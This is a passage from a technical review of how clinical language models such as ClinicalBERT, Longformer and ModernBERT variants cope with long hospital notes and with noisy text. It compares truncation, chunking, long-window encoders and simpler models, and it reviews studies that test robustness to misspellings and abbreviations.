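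Zhao, Diao and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of different feature extraction methods for applicable automated ICD coding*, used 6,947 records from a Chinese heart hospital. In each of their coding tasks, at most 4.6% of the records exceeded the input limit. They judged the effect of truncation to be small because the deleted text was mostly detailed descriptions of symptoms, but they did not test this. The inputs were also summaries of diagnoses, averaging 224 characters, so doctors had already done much of the selection of relevant facts.

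In a third collection, longer input appeared to help even though only 221 of the 2,749 notes (8%) exceeded 512 tokens. Jaiswal, Katz and colleagues (2023) labelled these Canadian primary care notes in *Identifying Risk Factors Associated With Lower Back Pain*. They compared BlueBERT on truncated notes with a version that processed whole notes in chunks and combined them with convolutional layers. The chunked version had a 4% higher macro AUC.

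The additional text probably did not cause all of this gain, since 92% of the notes were the same in both versions. The convolutional layers may have helped, and some of the difference could be chance. Two of the six risk factors appeared in only nine notes each, and macro AUC gives these rare factors the same weight as the common ones.

For some tasks, notes add little to structured data such as vital signs and laboratory measurements. When Hsu and colleagues predicted deaths in hospital from the first 24 hours of a stay, logistic regression on structured data alone reached a PR-AUC of 56.7%, and adding the notes raised it only to 57.5%. Losing part of a note can hardly change the predictions of a system that already has these measurements, but this does not hold for a system that relies on notes alone.

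Truncation is also fairly safe when extracting data from short reports. *Extracting structured data from unstructured breast imaging reports with transformer-based models* compares several ways to fit additional context into the input of BioMedBERT, the newer name for PubMedBERT. Truncating the context was no worse than more elaborate methods, and the researchers reached the same conclusion with BioBERT. The test covered at most 212 reports per item. Accuracy was often above 95% even with no added context, which left little room for any method to do better.

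### When truncation is costly

The table shows how truncation affects scores on different kinds of document, based on experiments by Dai's and Park's groups. The truncated model is RoBERTa or BERT, which reads the first 512 tokens, and the longer-input model is Longformer, which reads up to 4,096. Scores are micro F1, except for partisan news and newsgroup posts, where they are accuracy.

| Documents | Average tokens | First 512 | Longformer | Source |
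|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III discharge summaries | 2,737 | 56.1 | 68.2 | Dai and colleagues |
| European human rights cases | 2,532 | 73.5 | 81.0 | Dai and colleagues |
| Paired book summaries | 1,149 | 52.2 | 57.8 | Park and colleagues |
| Partisan news | 744 | 92.0 | 95.7 | Park and colleagues |
| EU laws | 708 | 73.1 | 54.5 | Park and colleagues |
| Single book summaries | 574 | 58.2 | 56.5 | Park and colleagues |
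| Newsgroup posts | 369 | 84.8 | 83.4 | Park and colleagues |

The gains are largest for the longest documents and mostly disappear below about 700 tokens. Longformer's very low score on EU laws is an exception that the amount of text can't explain, and it shows that a longer window can cause other problems. On the discharge summaries, about one point of Longformer's lead comes from its separate attention for each code. Dai and colleagues suggest considering long-document models when texts average around 2,000 tokens. MIMIC-III discharge summaries are well above that length, while most of the Italian letters and Chinese records are far below it.

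The number of labels probably matters too. The human rights cases are almost as long as the discharge summaries, but each case has about 1.5 labels out of ten possible, while each summary has about six codes out of 50. Truncation lowered scores by 7.5 points on the cases and 12.1 on the summaries. When a document has more labels, the evidence for at least one of them is more likely to lie beyond the cut. The two collections differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

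The position of the evidence can matter as much as the amount of text. On the human rights cases, 512 random tokens scored 79.0 and the opening scored 73.5, the reverse of the result for discharge summaries. Developers cannot assume that the opening is the best part to keep for a new type of document. A fact that appears in several sections will probably remain wherever the note is cut, but a complication that a doctor records only once, in the hospital course, may be lost.

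An average score can also hide a serious loss on a few long notes. If a hospital truncates 5% of its notes and accuracy on those notes falls by 20 percentage points, overall accuracy falls by only one point, which could easily pass for random variation. Developers can check by scoring the long notes separately. Park and colleagues did so for their benchmarks and found the same general pattern as on the full test sets. Zhao's and Torri's groups reported only how many of their records exceeded the limit, not how well their models performed on them.

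## Experiments with chunking, longer windows and simpler models

A developer who wants a prediction based on the whole note has three options. Chunking splits the note into pieces that fit the 512-token window and combines the results. A long-window encoder takes in 4,096 tokens or more at once. Older, simpler models, such as those that count words, have no window. Researchers have compared all three, mostly on discharge summaries, and models usually predicted better from the whole note than from its opening. Simpler models often did as well as BERT when both could use all the text.

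### How chunking works

Chunking splits the note's tokens into pieces of at most 510 and adds the CLS and separator tokens to each. The encoder then processes each piece as if it were a complete note, and a final step combines the results into one prediction.

The 2,576-token discharge summary from the earlier example splits into six pieces, the last with only 26 tokens. Each run of the attention mechanism computes about 1.6 million weights for six full-size pieces, compared with 6.6 million for the whole note at once.

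The cuts can fall in the middle of a sentence. To limit the damage, Sheu, Magdamo and colleagues (2026), in *Phenotyping antidepressant treatment response with deep learning in electronic health records*, let neighbouring pieces share 20% of their tokens, an overlap that would divide the example note into seven pieces. The damage may be small anyway. Su, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Classifying Long Clinical Documents with Pre-trained Transformers*, saw little difference when they cut only between sentences.

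The simplest way to combine the pieces is to compute a probability for each one and take the highest. This suits labels that can be determined from a single passage, such as a diagnosis that a doctor mentions once, but it produces more false alarms on long notes. If each piece had an independent 5% chance of getting a wrongly high probability, a six-piece note would have a 26% chance of at least one such error, and a 22-piece note would have a 68% chance.

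Taking the mean avoids this problem but weakens a decisive passage, which contributes under 5% of the result in a 22-piece note. The mean also gives the 26-token piece at the end of the example note the same weight as a full piece.

A third method combines the pieces before the model computes any probability. Each piece has a list of 768 numbers at its CLS token, and attention pooling mixes these lists:

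d = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ

Here h₁ to hₙ are the lists for the n pieces, and a₁ to aₙ are weights that add up to 1. During fine-tuning, the model learns which kinds of piece should get a large weight. A classifier then turns d into a probability. Some systems, including the one by Ji and colleagues, replace the weighted sum with a small second transformer, which also adjusts each list based on the others.

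### The formula in ClinicalBERT (Huang)

Huang and colleagues joined all of a patient's notes together, split the text into pieces and combined the probabilities with a formula that lies between the maximum and the mean:

P(readmission) = (Pmax + Pmean × n/c) / (1 + n/c)

Pmax is the highest probability among the n pieces, Pmean is their average, and c is a constant that controls how quickly weight shifts from Pmax to Pmean as n grows. Huang and colleagues chose c = 2 using validation data.

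Suppose the highest probability is 0.8 and the mean is 0.3. With two pieces, n/c is 1 and the result is (0.8 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.55. With eight pieces, n/c is 4 and the result is (0.8 + 1.2) / 5 = 0.40.

They reasoned that a plain mean would dilute the informative pieces, because many pieces contain nothing relevant to readmission. A maximum alone would be distorted by any piece that scored high by chance, which becomes more likely as the number of pieces grows. They report that the formula did 3–8% better than averaging.

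The formula also makes the result depend on how much clinicians write. The maximum has a weight of c/(c + n), which is a half for two pieces but only a twelfth for 22. Hsu and colleagues measured an average of 11,135 tokens per MIMIC-III stay, or roughly 22 pieces. Suppose one piece gets a probability of 0.9 and every other piece gets 0.05. A patient with two pieces scores 0.69, and one with 22 scores 0.16. At a cut-off of 0.5, the hospital would flag only the patient with the shorter record, although both records contain the same alarming passage. The longest records often belong to the sickest patients, so this could be a serious weakness, although a high mean would offset it if many of their pieces were alarming.

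More text did not clearly help Huang's model. It reached an AUC of 67.4 with notes from the first 24 to 48 hours of a stay and 67.2 with notes from the first 48 to 72 hours. The standard deviation across runs was almost four points, so the test could have missed a small benefit.

### Which way of combining works best

Su and colleagues compared several ways of combining pieces, using DistilBERT, a smaller, faster version of BERT, to detect obesity and 15 related diseases in the discharge summaries of 1,237 patients. The summaries averaged 1,836 tokens and were cut into pieces of 202 tokens. *Predicting Clinical Events Based on Raw Text* (Roussinov, Conkie and colleagues, 2022) also compared several ways of combining pieces, using ClinicalBERT on about 46,000 MIMIC-III stays to predict death and readmission over periods from a week to a year. The methods tested in both studies included an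 LSTM, an older type of network that takes the pieces one at a time and keeps a running memory.

| Way of combining the pieces | Su and colleagues: macro F1 | Roussinov and colleagues: AUC relative to the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 74.3 | not tested |
| Convolutional layer | 68.2 | not tested |
| LSTM | 37.5 | best |
| Joining the CLS lists end to end | not tested | 2% lower |
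| Mean of the CLS lists | 56.2 | 2% lower |
| Maximum of the CLS lists | not tested | 15% lower |
| No pieces, first 512 tokens only | 60.0 | not in this comparison |

The LSTM was the best method in one study and the worst in the other. Su and colleagues left the reason to future work, but the amount of training data may explain the difference, since 1,237 patients may be too few to train an LSTM from random starting values. Roussinov and colleagues found no significant difference between the LSTM, the mean and joining the lists end to end, so the choice among those three may matter little to a developer with plenty of data.

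A poor method of combining chunks can cancel the benefit of the extra text. In Su's experiment, the mean over the whole note scored 3.8 points lower than the first 512 tokens alone. In Roussinov's, taking the maximum scored 15% below the best method's average AUC of about 81, which would leave about 69, compared with 76 for ClinicalBERT on the first 512 tokens. This result is not evidence against Huang's formula, which uses the highest probability, because Roussinov's maximum took the highest value for each of the 768 numbers separately.

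Both groups also found that the encoder has to be trained along with the combining layer. When Su's group froze DistilBERT and trained only the layers above it, macro F1 was at most 46.8. Roussinov's versions with a frozen encoder had AUCs 9% and 12% lower than the best method.

Sheu and colleagues found that a simple majority vote across pieces of a patient's notes was good enough. They collected the notes that 3,996 patients accumulated between 4 and 12 weeks after starting an antidepressant, and a psychiatrist labelled each set according to whether the depression had improved. They tested four encoders in two ways. The first classified each piece as "improved" or "not improved" and took the majority label. The second used another transformer to combine the pieces.

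Voting generally scored slightly higher than the second transformer. The best example was BERT-large, a bigger version of BERT, which reached an AUC of 84 with voting. Sheu and colleagues suggest that each patient had too few pieces for the second transformer to learn from. The test set had only 350 patients, so small differences between the models could be due to chance.

### What chunking loses

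Each token can attend to every token in its own piece but to none in the other pieces. Suppose the third piece of a summary reports kidney failure and the fifth mentions that kidney function returned to normal after fluids. The encoder processes "kidney failure" without the later sentence, and the combining step receives only one list of 768 numbers from each piece. A second transformer can relate those lists, but it has no access to the words. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their formula may miss such connections within long notes.

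Voting and averaging also ignore the order of the pieces. This could matter for Sheu's task, because the psychiatrist labelled patients by the latest description of their mood. If a patient felt low in week 5 and much better in week 11, the label is "improved", but voting cannot give more weight to the later note.

For other tasks these losses appear small. When Su and colleagues gave the second transformer the position of each piece in the note, macro F1 fell from 74.3 to 71.5. Where a note mentions diabetes rarely matters for deciding whether the patient has it. Dai and colleagues' test of a smaller attention neighbourhood also suggests that the losses are small for ICD coding. Neither experiment included a task that depends on the sequence of events, which would be a harder test.

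### Simpler models that use the whole note

*Limitations of Transformers on Clinical Text Classification* (Gao, Alawad and colleagues, 2021) tested whether BERT was worth using on long notes. The study compared BlueBERT with a convolutional network and a small hierarchical attention network, which summarises short stretches of text and then combines the summaries. It used four ways of fitting long notes into BlueBERT, ranging from keeping the first 510 tokens to combining every piece of the note. The documents were MIMIC-III discharge summaries and 200,352 cancer pathology reports.

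The versions of BlueBERT that used whole notes beat the version that used only the first 510 tokens, in line with the truncation experiments. However, BlueBERT did not significantly beat the two simpler models, and it took about 75 seconds per 1,000 notes, compared with about 8 for the simpler models.

Roussinov and colleagues found the same tie on a different task and showed where it does not hold. Their main simple model learns a list of numbers for each word and short phrase, averages the lists over the whole document and passes the average to a classifier. It has no attention mechanism and ignores word order beyond those short phrases. The table gives AUC averaged over their ten prediction targets, six for readmission and four for death.

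| Text the model used | Averaged word lists | ClinicalBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Whole discharge summary, in pieces for ClinicalBERT | 80.6 | 80.6 |
| First 512 tokens | 74.0 | 76.4 |
| Last 512 tokens | 72.8 | 75.7 |
| Random 512 tokens | 72.8 | 73.5 |

When given the whole summary, the two models performed equally well, and ClinicalBERT did better only when both were limited to a short passage. Its advantage was largest for predicting death within 30 days from the last 512 tokens, where it scored 84.9 and the averaged lists scored 78.2. On random passages the advantage was small, and ClinicalBERT was significantly better on only three of the ten targets.

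Using the whole summary instead of the first 512 tokens raised average AUC by 4.2 points for ClinicalBERT and by 6.6 points for the simple model. Logistic regression on word counts, the most basic method in the study, averaged 77.8 on whole summaries, higher than ClinicalBERT on the first 512 tokens. A hospital that can choose only between these two might therefore do better with word counts, at least for these predictions.

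When Roussinov and colleagues restricted the simple model to single words instead of phrases of up to three words, it lost 3.2% of its AUC, probably because "no chest pain" and "chest pain" then look more alike. The restriction also cut processing time by 84%.

Results from other comparisons have been mixed, with some favoring the encoder and some the simpler model. In each row of the next table, the encoder processed the full text in pieces, and the simpler model had no length limit. A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that draws a boundary between two groups of examples, here using word counts.

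| Task and score | Simpler model | Encoder in pieces | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days, PR-AUC | word counts, 67.4 | ClinicalBERT (Huang), 70.1 | Huang and colleagues |
| Readmission within 30 days, AUC | averaged word lists, 74.3 | ClinicalBERT, 74.1 | Roussinov and colleagues |
| Death within 30 days, AUC | averaged word lists, 87.5 | ClinicalBERT, 87.6 | Roussinov and colleagues |
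| Obesity and 15 related diseases, macro F1 | SVM, 67.6 | DistilBERT, 74.3 | Su and colleagues |
| Severe chest injury, AUC | SVM, 91.0 | DistilBERT, 88.6 | Su and colleagues |

Huang's lead of 2.7 points is about one standard deviation across the test runs. The chest injury task used notes from a patient's first hour in a trauma centre, and Su and colleagues suggest that a few key words were enough to identify a serious injury. They also cut the training set to 722 examples to balance the two classes, and a large encoder has more trouble learning from so few. DistilBERT won clearly on the 16 diseases, where the labels include a "questionable" category that may depend more on how a doctor phrases a finding than on whether the disease's name appears.

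### Why BERT gains so little on whole notes

One of the two causes Gao and colleagues proposed is that attention becomes diluted. BERT's pretraining teaches it to use relations among all the words in a passage, but the correct code for a 2,000-word note may depend on only a handful of words.

Attention can give a key word less weight as the text gets longer. The mechanism gives every token a raw score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, with each weight proportional to e raised to the score. Suppose the word "carcinoma" scores 5 and every other token scores 0. "Carcinoma" gets 84% of the weight in a 30-token sentence, 23% in a 510-token piece and 3.5% in a 4,096-token window. Fine-tuning can compensate by teaching the model to give the word a higher score, and a score of about 7.9 would restore the 84% in the 510-token piece. But the model has to learn this from labelled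 examples, which are often scarce.

The other proposed cause is that WordPiece splits key words. A convolutional network that works on whole words has one vector for "naloxone", whereas BlueBERT has to recognise the drug from four pieces. Researchers can test this by giving a simple model the same word pieces that BERT uses. If its score falls, the splitting must be responsible, because nothing else has changed. Gao and colleagues concluded that both the pretraining and the splitting may limit BERT's performance on long clinical documents.

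Other results suggest that splitting medical words into pieces is the weaker explanation. It would also hurt BERT on short passages, but Roussinov's ClinicalBERT beat the averaged word lists on the opening and the end of the summaries. PubMedBERT, which keeps far more medical words whole, scored lower than BioBERT in Ji and colleagues' test on longer input.

A simpler explanation for the tie on whole notes may be that long notes repeat information. In a 512-token passage, a condition might appear once, in a phrase such as "unlikely to be pneumonia", so a model that uses context has an advantage. Over a whole summary, the same condition may appear in the history, the hospital course and the discharge diagnosis, so counting the mentions works nearly as well as understanding each one. None of these experiments tested this explanation directly.

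### Encoders with longer windows

Long-window encoders avoid splitting the note by computing fewer attention weights. Li, Wehbe and colleagues (2022) built Clinical-Longformer and Clinical-BigBird, clinical versions of two general-purpose models that take 4,096 tokens. Both use sparse attention, in which each token attends to its neighbours and a few "global" tokens, such as CLS, attend to the whole text. With 512 neighbours per token, a 4,096-token input needs about 2.1 million local weights, compared with 16.8 million with full attention. BigBird also links some tokens at random.

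Distant words can still influence each other indirectly, because information spreads between neighbouring tokens layer by layer, and global tokens carry it across longer distances in fewer layers. Li and colleagues continued pretraining both models on about 2 million MIMIC-III notes, which took more than two weeks per model on six GPUs.

Their document classification tests compare long windows with chunking fairly, because the 512-token models used the same text, up to 4,096 tokens, in pieces. One task was to predict acute kidney injury from notes written in the first 24 hours of intensive care. Clinical-Longformer reached an AUC of 76.2, Clinical-BigBird 75.5 and ClinicalBERT 73.8. BioBERT reached only 53.4, barely above chance. BioBERT was pretrained on research papers rather than hospital notes, but 20 points is a very large gap between two models of identical design, and BioBERT's fine-tuning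 on this task may have failed.

The long-window models also did better on text short enough for any BERT model to read in full. On MedNLI, whose sentence pairs average 39 tokens, Clinical-Longformer was right 84.2% of the time and ClinicalBERT 81.2%. That three-point gain is larger than the 2.4-point gain on kidney injury, even though a longer window doesn't help with a 39-token input. Li and colleagues attribute the MedNLI gain to pretraining on longer passages. Clinical-Longformer and ClinicalBERT also started from different general-purpose models and split words differently, so window length probably explains only part of Clinical-Longformer's lead on long notes.

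In extraction, Clinical-Longformer beat ClinicalBERT by 3.2 points of F1 on the collection with the longest documents, which average 5,134 tokens, and by 2.3 to 2.7 points on three collections of shorter documents. Li and colleagues describe the gain on the longest documents as almost twice the others, but their scores show a smaller difference.

On questions about the relations between medical facts, Clinical-Longformer gave exactly the right answer 91.1% of the time, while ClinicalBERT did so 84.9% of the time. However, the question set is a weak basis for conclusions. Li, Wehbe and colleagues (2023) note in a later version of the study, *A Comparative Study of Pretrained Language Models for Long Clinical Text*, that a partly automatic process generated the questions from templates and that some answers are incomplete. They treat the result as a proof of concept.

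An average MIMIC-III discharge summary fits in a 4,096-token window, but the longest text in the kidney injury data had 20,857 tokens, so even models with this window truncated it.

Two encoders from 2025 extend the window to 8,192 tokens. Both build on ModernBERT, a general-purpose encoder that replaces BERT's learned vector for each position with rotary position embeddings. These rotate pairs of numbers in each token's representation by an angle proportional to its position, so the attention score between two tokens reflects how far apart they are. A formula gives the angle for any position, including those past 512, where BERT's learned vectors end.

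*Clinical ModernBERT* (Lee, Wu and Chiang, 2025) continued ModernBERT's pretraining on PubMed abstracts, MIMIC-IV notes and descriptions of medical codes. This pretraining began with 128-token passages, and Sounack and colleagues describe it as staying at that length throughout. A model cannot learn from a 128-token passage how a hospital course relates to a history 1,500 tokens earlier, so it must rely for that on what ModernBERT had already learned from general text. BioClinical ModernBERT was pretrained on full-length inputs and a larger body of text.

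The table compares these encoders' F1 scores on three tasks. The i2b2 collections are annotated sets of hospital notes. The first task is to mark medical concepts in notes averaging 1,459 tokens, and the second is to find names, dates and other identifying details in records averaging 5,134 tokens. The third is to decide which of 14 conditions a patient has, using long MIMIC-III notes. Scores for the first two tasks come from Lee and colleagues' 2025 paper, except those for Clinical-BigBird, which come from Li and colleagues. Scores for the third task come from Sounack and colleagues.

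| Model | Window | Medical concepts | Identifying details | 14 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioBERT | 512 | 86.6 | 92.9 | 26.6 |
| ClinicalBERT | 512 | 86.0 | 92.8 | 25.8 |
| Clinical-BigBird | 4,096 | 87.2 | 95.2 | 26.5 |
| Clinical-Longformer | 4,096 | 88.6 | 96.0 | 46.4 |
| ModernBERT, no medical pretraining | 8,192 | 87.5 | 94.8 | 48.4 |
| Clinical ModernBERT | 8,192 | 88.3 | 96.6 | 54.9 |
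| BioClinical ModernBERT | 8,192 | not tested | not tested | 58.1 |

Longer windows improved extraction by a few points at most, as expected for a task that rarely needs more than a sentence of context. The strongest result in favour of long windows came on the 14 conditions, where the best long-window encoder scored more than twice as high as ClinicalBERT. Window length does not explain all of that difference. Clinical-BigBird takes in eight times as much text as BioBERT but scored the same. BioMed-RoBERTa, a 512-token model pretrained on scientific papers, scored 36.8 and beat Clinical-BigBird by 10 points.

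Sounack and colleagues do not specify whether they truncated notes or split them into pieces for the 512-token models. If they truncated the notes, the comparison combines the loss from truncation with every other difference between the models. They attribute BioClinical ModernBERT's gains to both its clinical pretraining and its longer input. ModernBERT scored 48.4 without medical pretraining, which suggests that the newer design and longer window matter a lot. Clinical pretraining then added as many as 10 points.

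Clinical ModernBERT gained 6.5 points over ModernBERT, so pretraining on 128-token passages did not prevent it from using long notes. BioClinical ModernBERT scored another 3.2 points higher, but the two models also differ in the amount and variety of their pretraining text, so it is unclear from this experiment how much of that gain came from longer passages.

Even the best of these scores is low for clinical use. A larger version of BioClinical ModernBERT reached 60.8. The training set had only 1,589 notes for 14 conditions, so a shortage of labelled examples may now limit performance more than window length does.

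### Pieces or a longer window

Chunking and long windows gave similar results when researchers compared them on the same text. On kidney injury, Clinical-Longformer scored 2.4 points higher than ClinicalBERT with chunking. In Dai and colleagues' ICD coding experiments, the model that split notes into chunks scored slightly higher than Longformer. Sheu and colleagues found that BERT-large with chunking did about as well as Longformer-large, with slightly higher point estimates.

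Sheu's study divided the patients into four groups by the amount of text. Accuracy was fairly stable across the groups but somewhat lower in the one with the most text. The drop appeared smaller for the Longformer models, which had to make fewer cuts. Each group had fewer than 100 test patients, so this is only weak evidence that longer windows help most with the longest records.

The two options take about the same time. Sounack and colleagues measured about 98,000 tokens per second for BERT on full 512-token inputs and about 74,000 for BioClinical ModernBERT on 4,096-token inputs. At those speeds, BERT would need about 0.031 seconds to process the example note as six padded pieces (3,072 tokens), and BioClinical ModernBERT would need about 0.035 seconds for the 2,576 actual tokens. Clinical ModernBERT was slower, at about 44,000 tokens per second, because the released model's configuration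 file follows the older BERT design.

A longer window also simplifies the software, because the developer no longer has to choose a way of combining pieces, and Su's and Roussinov's results show how much harm a bad choice can do. Chunking is still sometimes necessary. The typical emergency patient in Patterson and colleagues' study had 98,308 tokens on file, enough to fill BioClinical ModernBERT's window 12 times.

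### Large language models

Generative models can also process long notes, and Sounack and colleagues suggest that this is partly why researchers have come to prefer them. Unlike in an encoder, each token attends only to the tokens before it, so the model's representation of an early mention of kidney failure cannot reflect a later sentence about recovery. The model can still use that sentence when it writes its answer, because the whole note comes before the answer.

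None of the experiments above compares a generative model with these encoders on the same whole notes, so they do not show whether a large language model would beat BioClinical ModernBERT's 58.1 on the 14 conditions, or whether its accuracy would fall as notes lengthen.

Some loss of accuracy is plausible because generative models also convert attention scores into weights that add up to 1. In the earlier example, "carcinoma" would get only 0.15% of the weight in a 98,308-token record. Large models have many layers and may learn much sharper scores, so the example does not show how much accuracy they would lose. Scoring the longest records separately, as Sheu did, would measure the loss directly and would need no new labels.

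## Tests with misspellings, abbreviations and other noise

A model can still make errors on text that fits in its window if the spelling or shorthand was rare in pretraining. Researchers usually measure this with perturbation tests, which make small changes to the input, such as adding a typo, and record how far the score falls. In one test, altering a single word lowered ClinicalBERT's score by several points, although the inputs were short and the errors artificial.

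### How a typo or abbreviation reaches the model

WordPiece splits a word from left to right, each time taking the longest piece in its vocabulary. Even when a medical term is spelled correctly, the pieces often have no medical meaning. BERT's tokenizer splits "nephrectomy", the removal of a kidney, into "ne", "ph", "re", "ct" and "omy" (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Sun and Su, *Biomedical Language Models are Robust to Sub-optimal Tokenization*, 2023). "Paracetamol" becomes "para", "ce", "tam" and "ol" (El Boukkouri, Ferret and colleagues, *CharacterBERT*, 2020). "HER2", a receptor gene linked to breast cancer, becomes "HER" and "2", which *CancerBERT* (2021) describes as a poor representation of the gene.

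A typo changes how the tokenizer splits a word. If a doctor types "hypretension" for "hypertension", the usual first piece, "hyper", no longer matches, so the tokenizer starts with a different piece and may also split the rest of the word differently. The encoder then receives a sequence of pieces that may never have occurred in its pretraining text, and it has to infer the word from context.

Splitting a correctly spelled word seems to do little harm. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues built a tokenizer that cuts medical words much closer to their meaningful parts than PubMedBERT's does. They pretrained one model with each tokenizer, keeping everything else the same. The two models scored almost equally at recognising and linking medical terms in research abstracts, which is further evidence against Gao and colleagues' suggestion that split keywords hold BERT back. This result does not show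 that the models can handle misspelled notes. A model can learn what the pieces of a correctly spelled word mean together because the tokenizer always splits the word the same way, but each typo can produce a new sequence.

Capital letters cause a similar problem, because BioBERT and ClinicalBERT distinguish upper from lower case. Paik and von der Wense (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Uncased Tokenization for Clinical Notes*, pretrained case-sensitive and case-insensitive versions of BERT on MIMIC-III and then evaluated them on text converted to capitals. Even after the longer of two rounds of clinical pretraining, the case-sensitive version lost 21.5 points on MedNLI, a test of reasoning about pairs of clinical sentences, and 16.4 points in concept extraction. The case-insensitive version lost nothing, because its tokenizer ignores case.

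Text entirely in capitals is an extreme test, but ignoring case also reduced the number of tokens in MIMIC-III by 11%, compared with 4% for ordinary web text. A window of the same size would therefore hold about 13% more of a note.

Familiar abbreviations can also mislead. Agrawal, Hegselmann and colleagues point out in *Large Language Models are Few-Shot Clinical Information Extractors* (2022) that "pt" can mean patient, prothrombin time (a clotting test), physical therapy or posterior tibial. The encoder receives the same tokens in every case and has to work out the meaning from nearby words. Doctors misread abbreviations too. According to a survey cited in *Deciphering Abbreviations in Malaysian Clinical Notes Using Machine Learning*, 9–12% of physicians in Malaysia had made wrong diagnoses and given wrong treatments as a result.

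### ClinicalBERT on altered text

In *Deep learning models are not robust against noise in clinical text*, Moradi, Blagec and Samwald (2021) fine-tuned ClinicalBERT on four tasks and then altered the test data in 16 ways. Seven character-level methods deleted, inserted, doubled or swapped letters, replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, changed upper and lower case, or substituted common misspellings from Wikipedia.

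The other nine methods changed words. They replaced phrases with abbreviations, expanded abbreviations, removed or repeated a word, reordered words, negated a sentence, substituted a synonym, or gave a verb the wrong number or a different tense. Removal, reordering, negation and synonyms can change what a sentence means. For these four methods, the researchers checked the samples by hand, corrected the labels where necessary and stopped at 200 samples per method and data set.

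The table shows the average number of points ClinicalBERT lost. The similarity score is the correlation with human ratings, multiplied by 100.

| Task and score | Original text | One character-level change | Up to four | One word-level change | Up to four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking patients, treatments and outcomes in trial abstracts, F1 | 73.61 | −6.1 | −12.0 | −7.3 | −12.0 |
| Identifying relations between medical concepts in patient reports, micro F1 | 73.17 | −4.5 | −10.1 | −5.6 | −10.6 |
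| MedNLI, accuracy | 82.35 | −6.3 | −12.2 | −6.2 | −11.2 |
| Rating the similarity of two clinical sentences | 83.71 | −8.1 | −13.1 | −8.5 | −13.4 |

The first alteration caused the largest drop in performance, and three more at most roughly doubled that drop. Performance fell least on identifying relations, possibly because the answer depends on a few specific terms that the alteration often left unchanged. Repeating the fine-tuning three times did not significantly change the results.

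In MedNLI, the model has to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The next table lists each kind of alteration and ClinicalBERT's accuracy after one such alteration.

| Alteration | Example | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misspelling | "pacemkaer" | 73.92 | 8.4 |
| Changed letter case | "NASAL congestion" | 75.17 | 7.2 |
| Phrase replaced with abbreviation | "SOB" for "shortness of breath" | 75.19 | 7.2 |
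| Doubled letter | "abdomminal" | 76.11 | 6.2 |
| Wrong verb number | "the patient have been given" | 76.47 | 5.9 |
| Abbreviation expanded | "gastrointestinal" for "GI" | 77.62 | 4.7 |
| Repeated word | "seizure seizure activity" | 78.96 | 3.4 |

Abbreviations lowered accuracy by 7.2 points, or about 100 more wrong answers on the 1,422 test pairs. Expanding abbreviations also lowered accuracy, even though it should make the text clearer. In MedNLI, the model compares two sentences, so changing a term in only one of them may remove a word match that the model relied on. The expansion list may also have contained some wrong meanings. A wrong verb ending lowered accuracy by nearly six points, which suggests that much of the loss comes from unfamiliar wording in general, whether or not it obscures a medical term.

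Some of the failures came from misspellings that look trivial to a human reader. ClinicalBERT correctly labelled "No apparent residual symptoms" as contradicting a sentence about severe abdominal pain, but failed to do so when the sentences contained "symtpoms" and "seveer".

To check that the altered text was still readable, Moradi and colleagues showed 50 samples to ten readers who had medical degrees or were studying medicine. Thirty samples came from the 12 methods that should leave the meaning intact. Most readers judged that 26 of these (87%) kept their meaning and that one did not, and they were evenly divided on the other three. One changed sample in 30 is too few to explain losses of five to eight points, though the ties leave some room for doubt. Only six of the 20 samples from the other four methods kept their meaning, so the manual checks were necessary. The readers did not attempt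 the tasks, so the study does not show how much accuracy people would lose on the same text.

### From altered sentences to whole notes

The losses Moradi's group measured probably do not apply directly to predictions from whole notes. MedNLI pairs average 39 tokens, or roughly 23 to 31 words, so one altered word per pair is a high rate. At that rate, a 2,061-word discharge summary would have about 65 to 90 altered words. The researchers did not base their rate on counts of errors in real notes, and one of their four data sets consisted of trial abstracts, which are edited text.

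Longer documents also give a model more clues to use when some words are misspelled. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), researchers added severe typos, at a rate of 20%, to the input of a small language model. The typos changed 28% of its decisions on HANS, a set of general-language sentence pairs, but at most 3% on short descriptions of patients for triage, because enough clinical clues survived. ClinicalBERT's losses on sentence pairs may therefore overstate the effect of noise on notes that mention the same condition several times. They are a better guide to extraction, where a misspelled drug name may be the only mention of that drug.

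ClinicalBERT was pretrained on MIMIC-III notes, which contain natural errors and shorthand, so it had already learned some forms of noise. MedNLI's sentences also come from MIMIC-III, and Alsentzer and colleagues did not remove the test notes from the pretraining text, though they expected the effect to be negligible. ClinicalBERT may therefore have been pretrained on some of the original "clean" test sentences but not on the altered versions, which would slightly exaggerate the measured loss in performance.

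### Models that work from characters

CharacterBERT replaces WordPiece with a network that builds one representation for each whole word from its letters. The network represents each letter as 16 numbers, applies filters that span one to seven letters, and combines their outputs into the same 768-number format that BERT uses. A typo changes only some of these outputs, so the misspelled word's representation can remain close to that of the original. Each word also takes up only one place in the window, so 510 places would hold 510 words (counting punctuation marks) instead of the roughly 300 estimated earlier for BERT.

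El Boukkouri and colleagues pretrained BERT and CharacterBERT on the same general and medical text, including MIMIC-III, and fine-tuned each ten times. On unaltered MedNLI test data, the medical versions differed by less than one point. When the researchers misspelled 40% of the test words, CharacterBERT was about five points ahead. Adding misspellings to the training data made both models more robust, and for a hospital that already uses ClinicalBERT, this is cheaper than switching to CharacterBERT. CharacterBERT took about twice as long as BERT to pretrain but ran slightly faster after fine-tuning.

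The advantage of character-based models is smaller on real errors. In *Detecting Misspelled Drug Names Using Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lu, McConeghy and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same two medical models to tell misspelled drug names from correct ones. The training errors were artificial, but the real test names came from nursing home records, which contained mistakes such as "simethacone" for "simethicone" and "Zorfan" for "Zofran".

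| Test names, none used in training | BERT, F1 | CharacterBERT, F1 | BERT, AUC | CharacterBERT, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard drug names with artificial errors | 85.9 | 83.3 | 94.7 | 90.6 |
| Names from nursing home records | 66.9 | 69.6 | 78.6 | 78.8 |

Both models did much worse on the real records, and scores differed far more between the two sets of names than between the two models. Training on artificial typos therefore only partly prepares a model for a real institution's mistakes and local naming habits.

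### Working out what abbreviations mean

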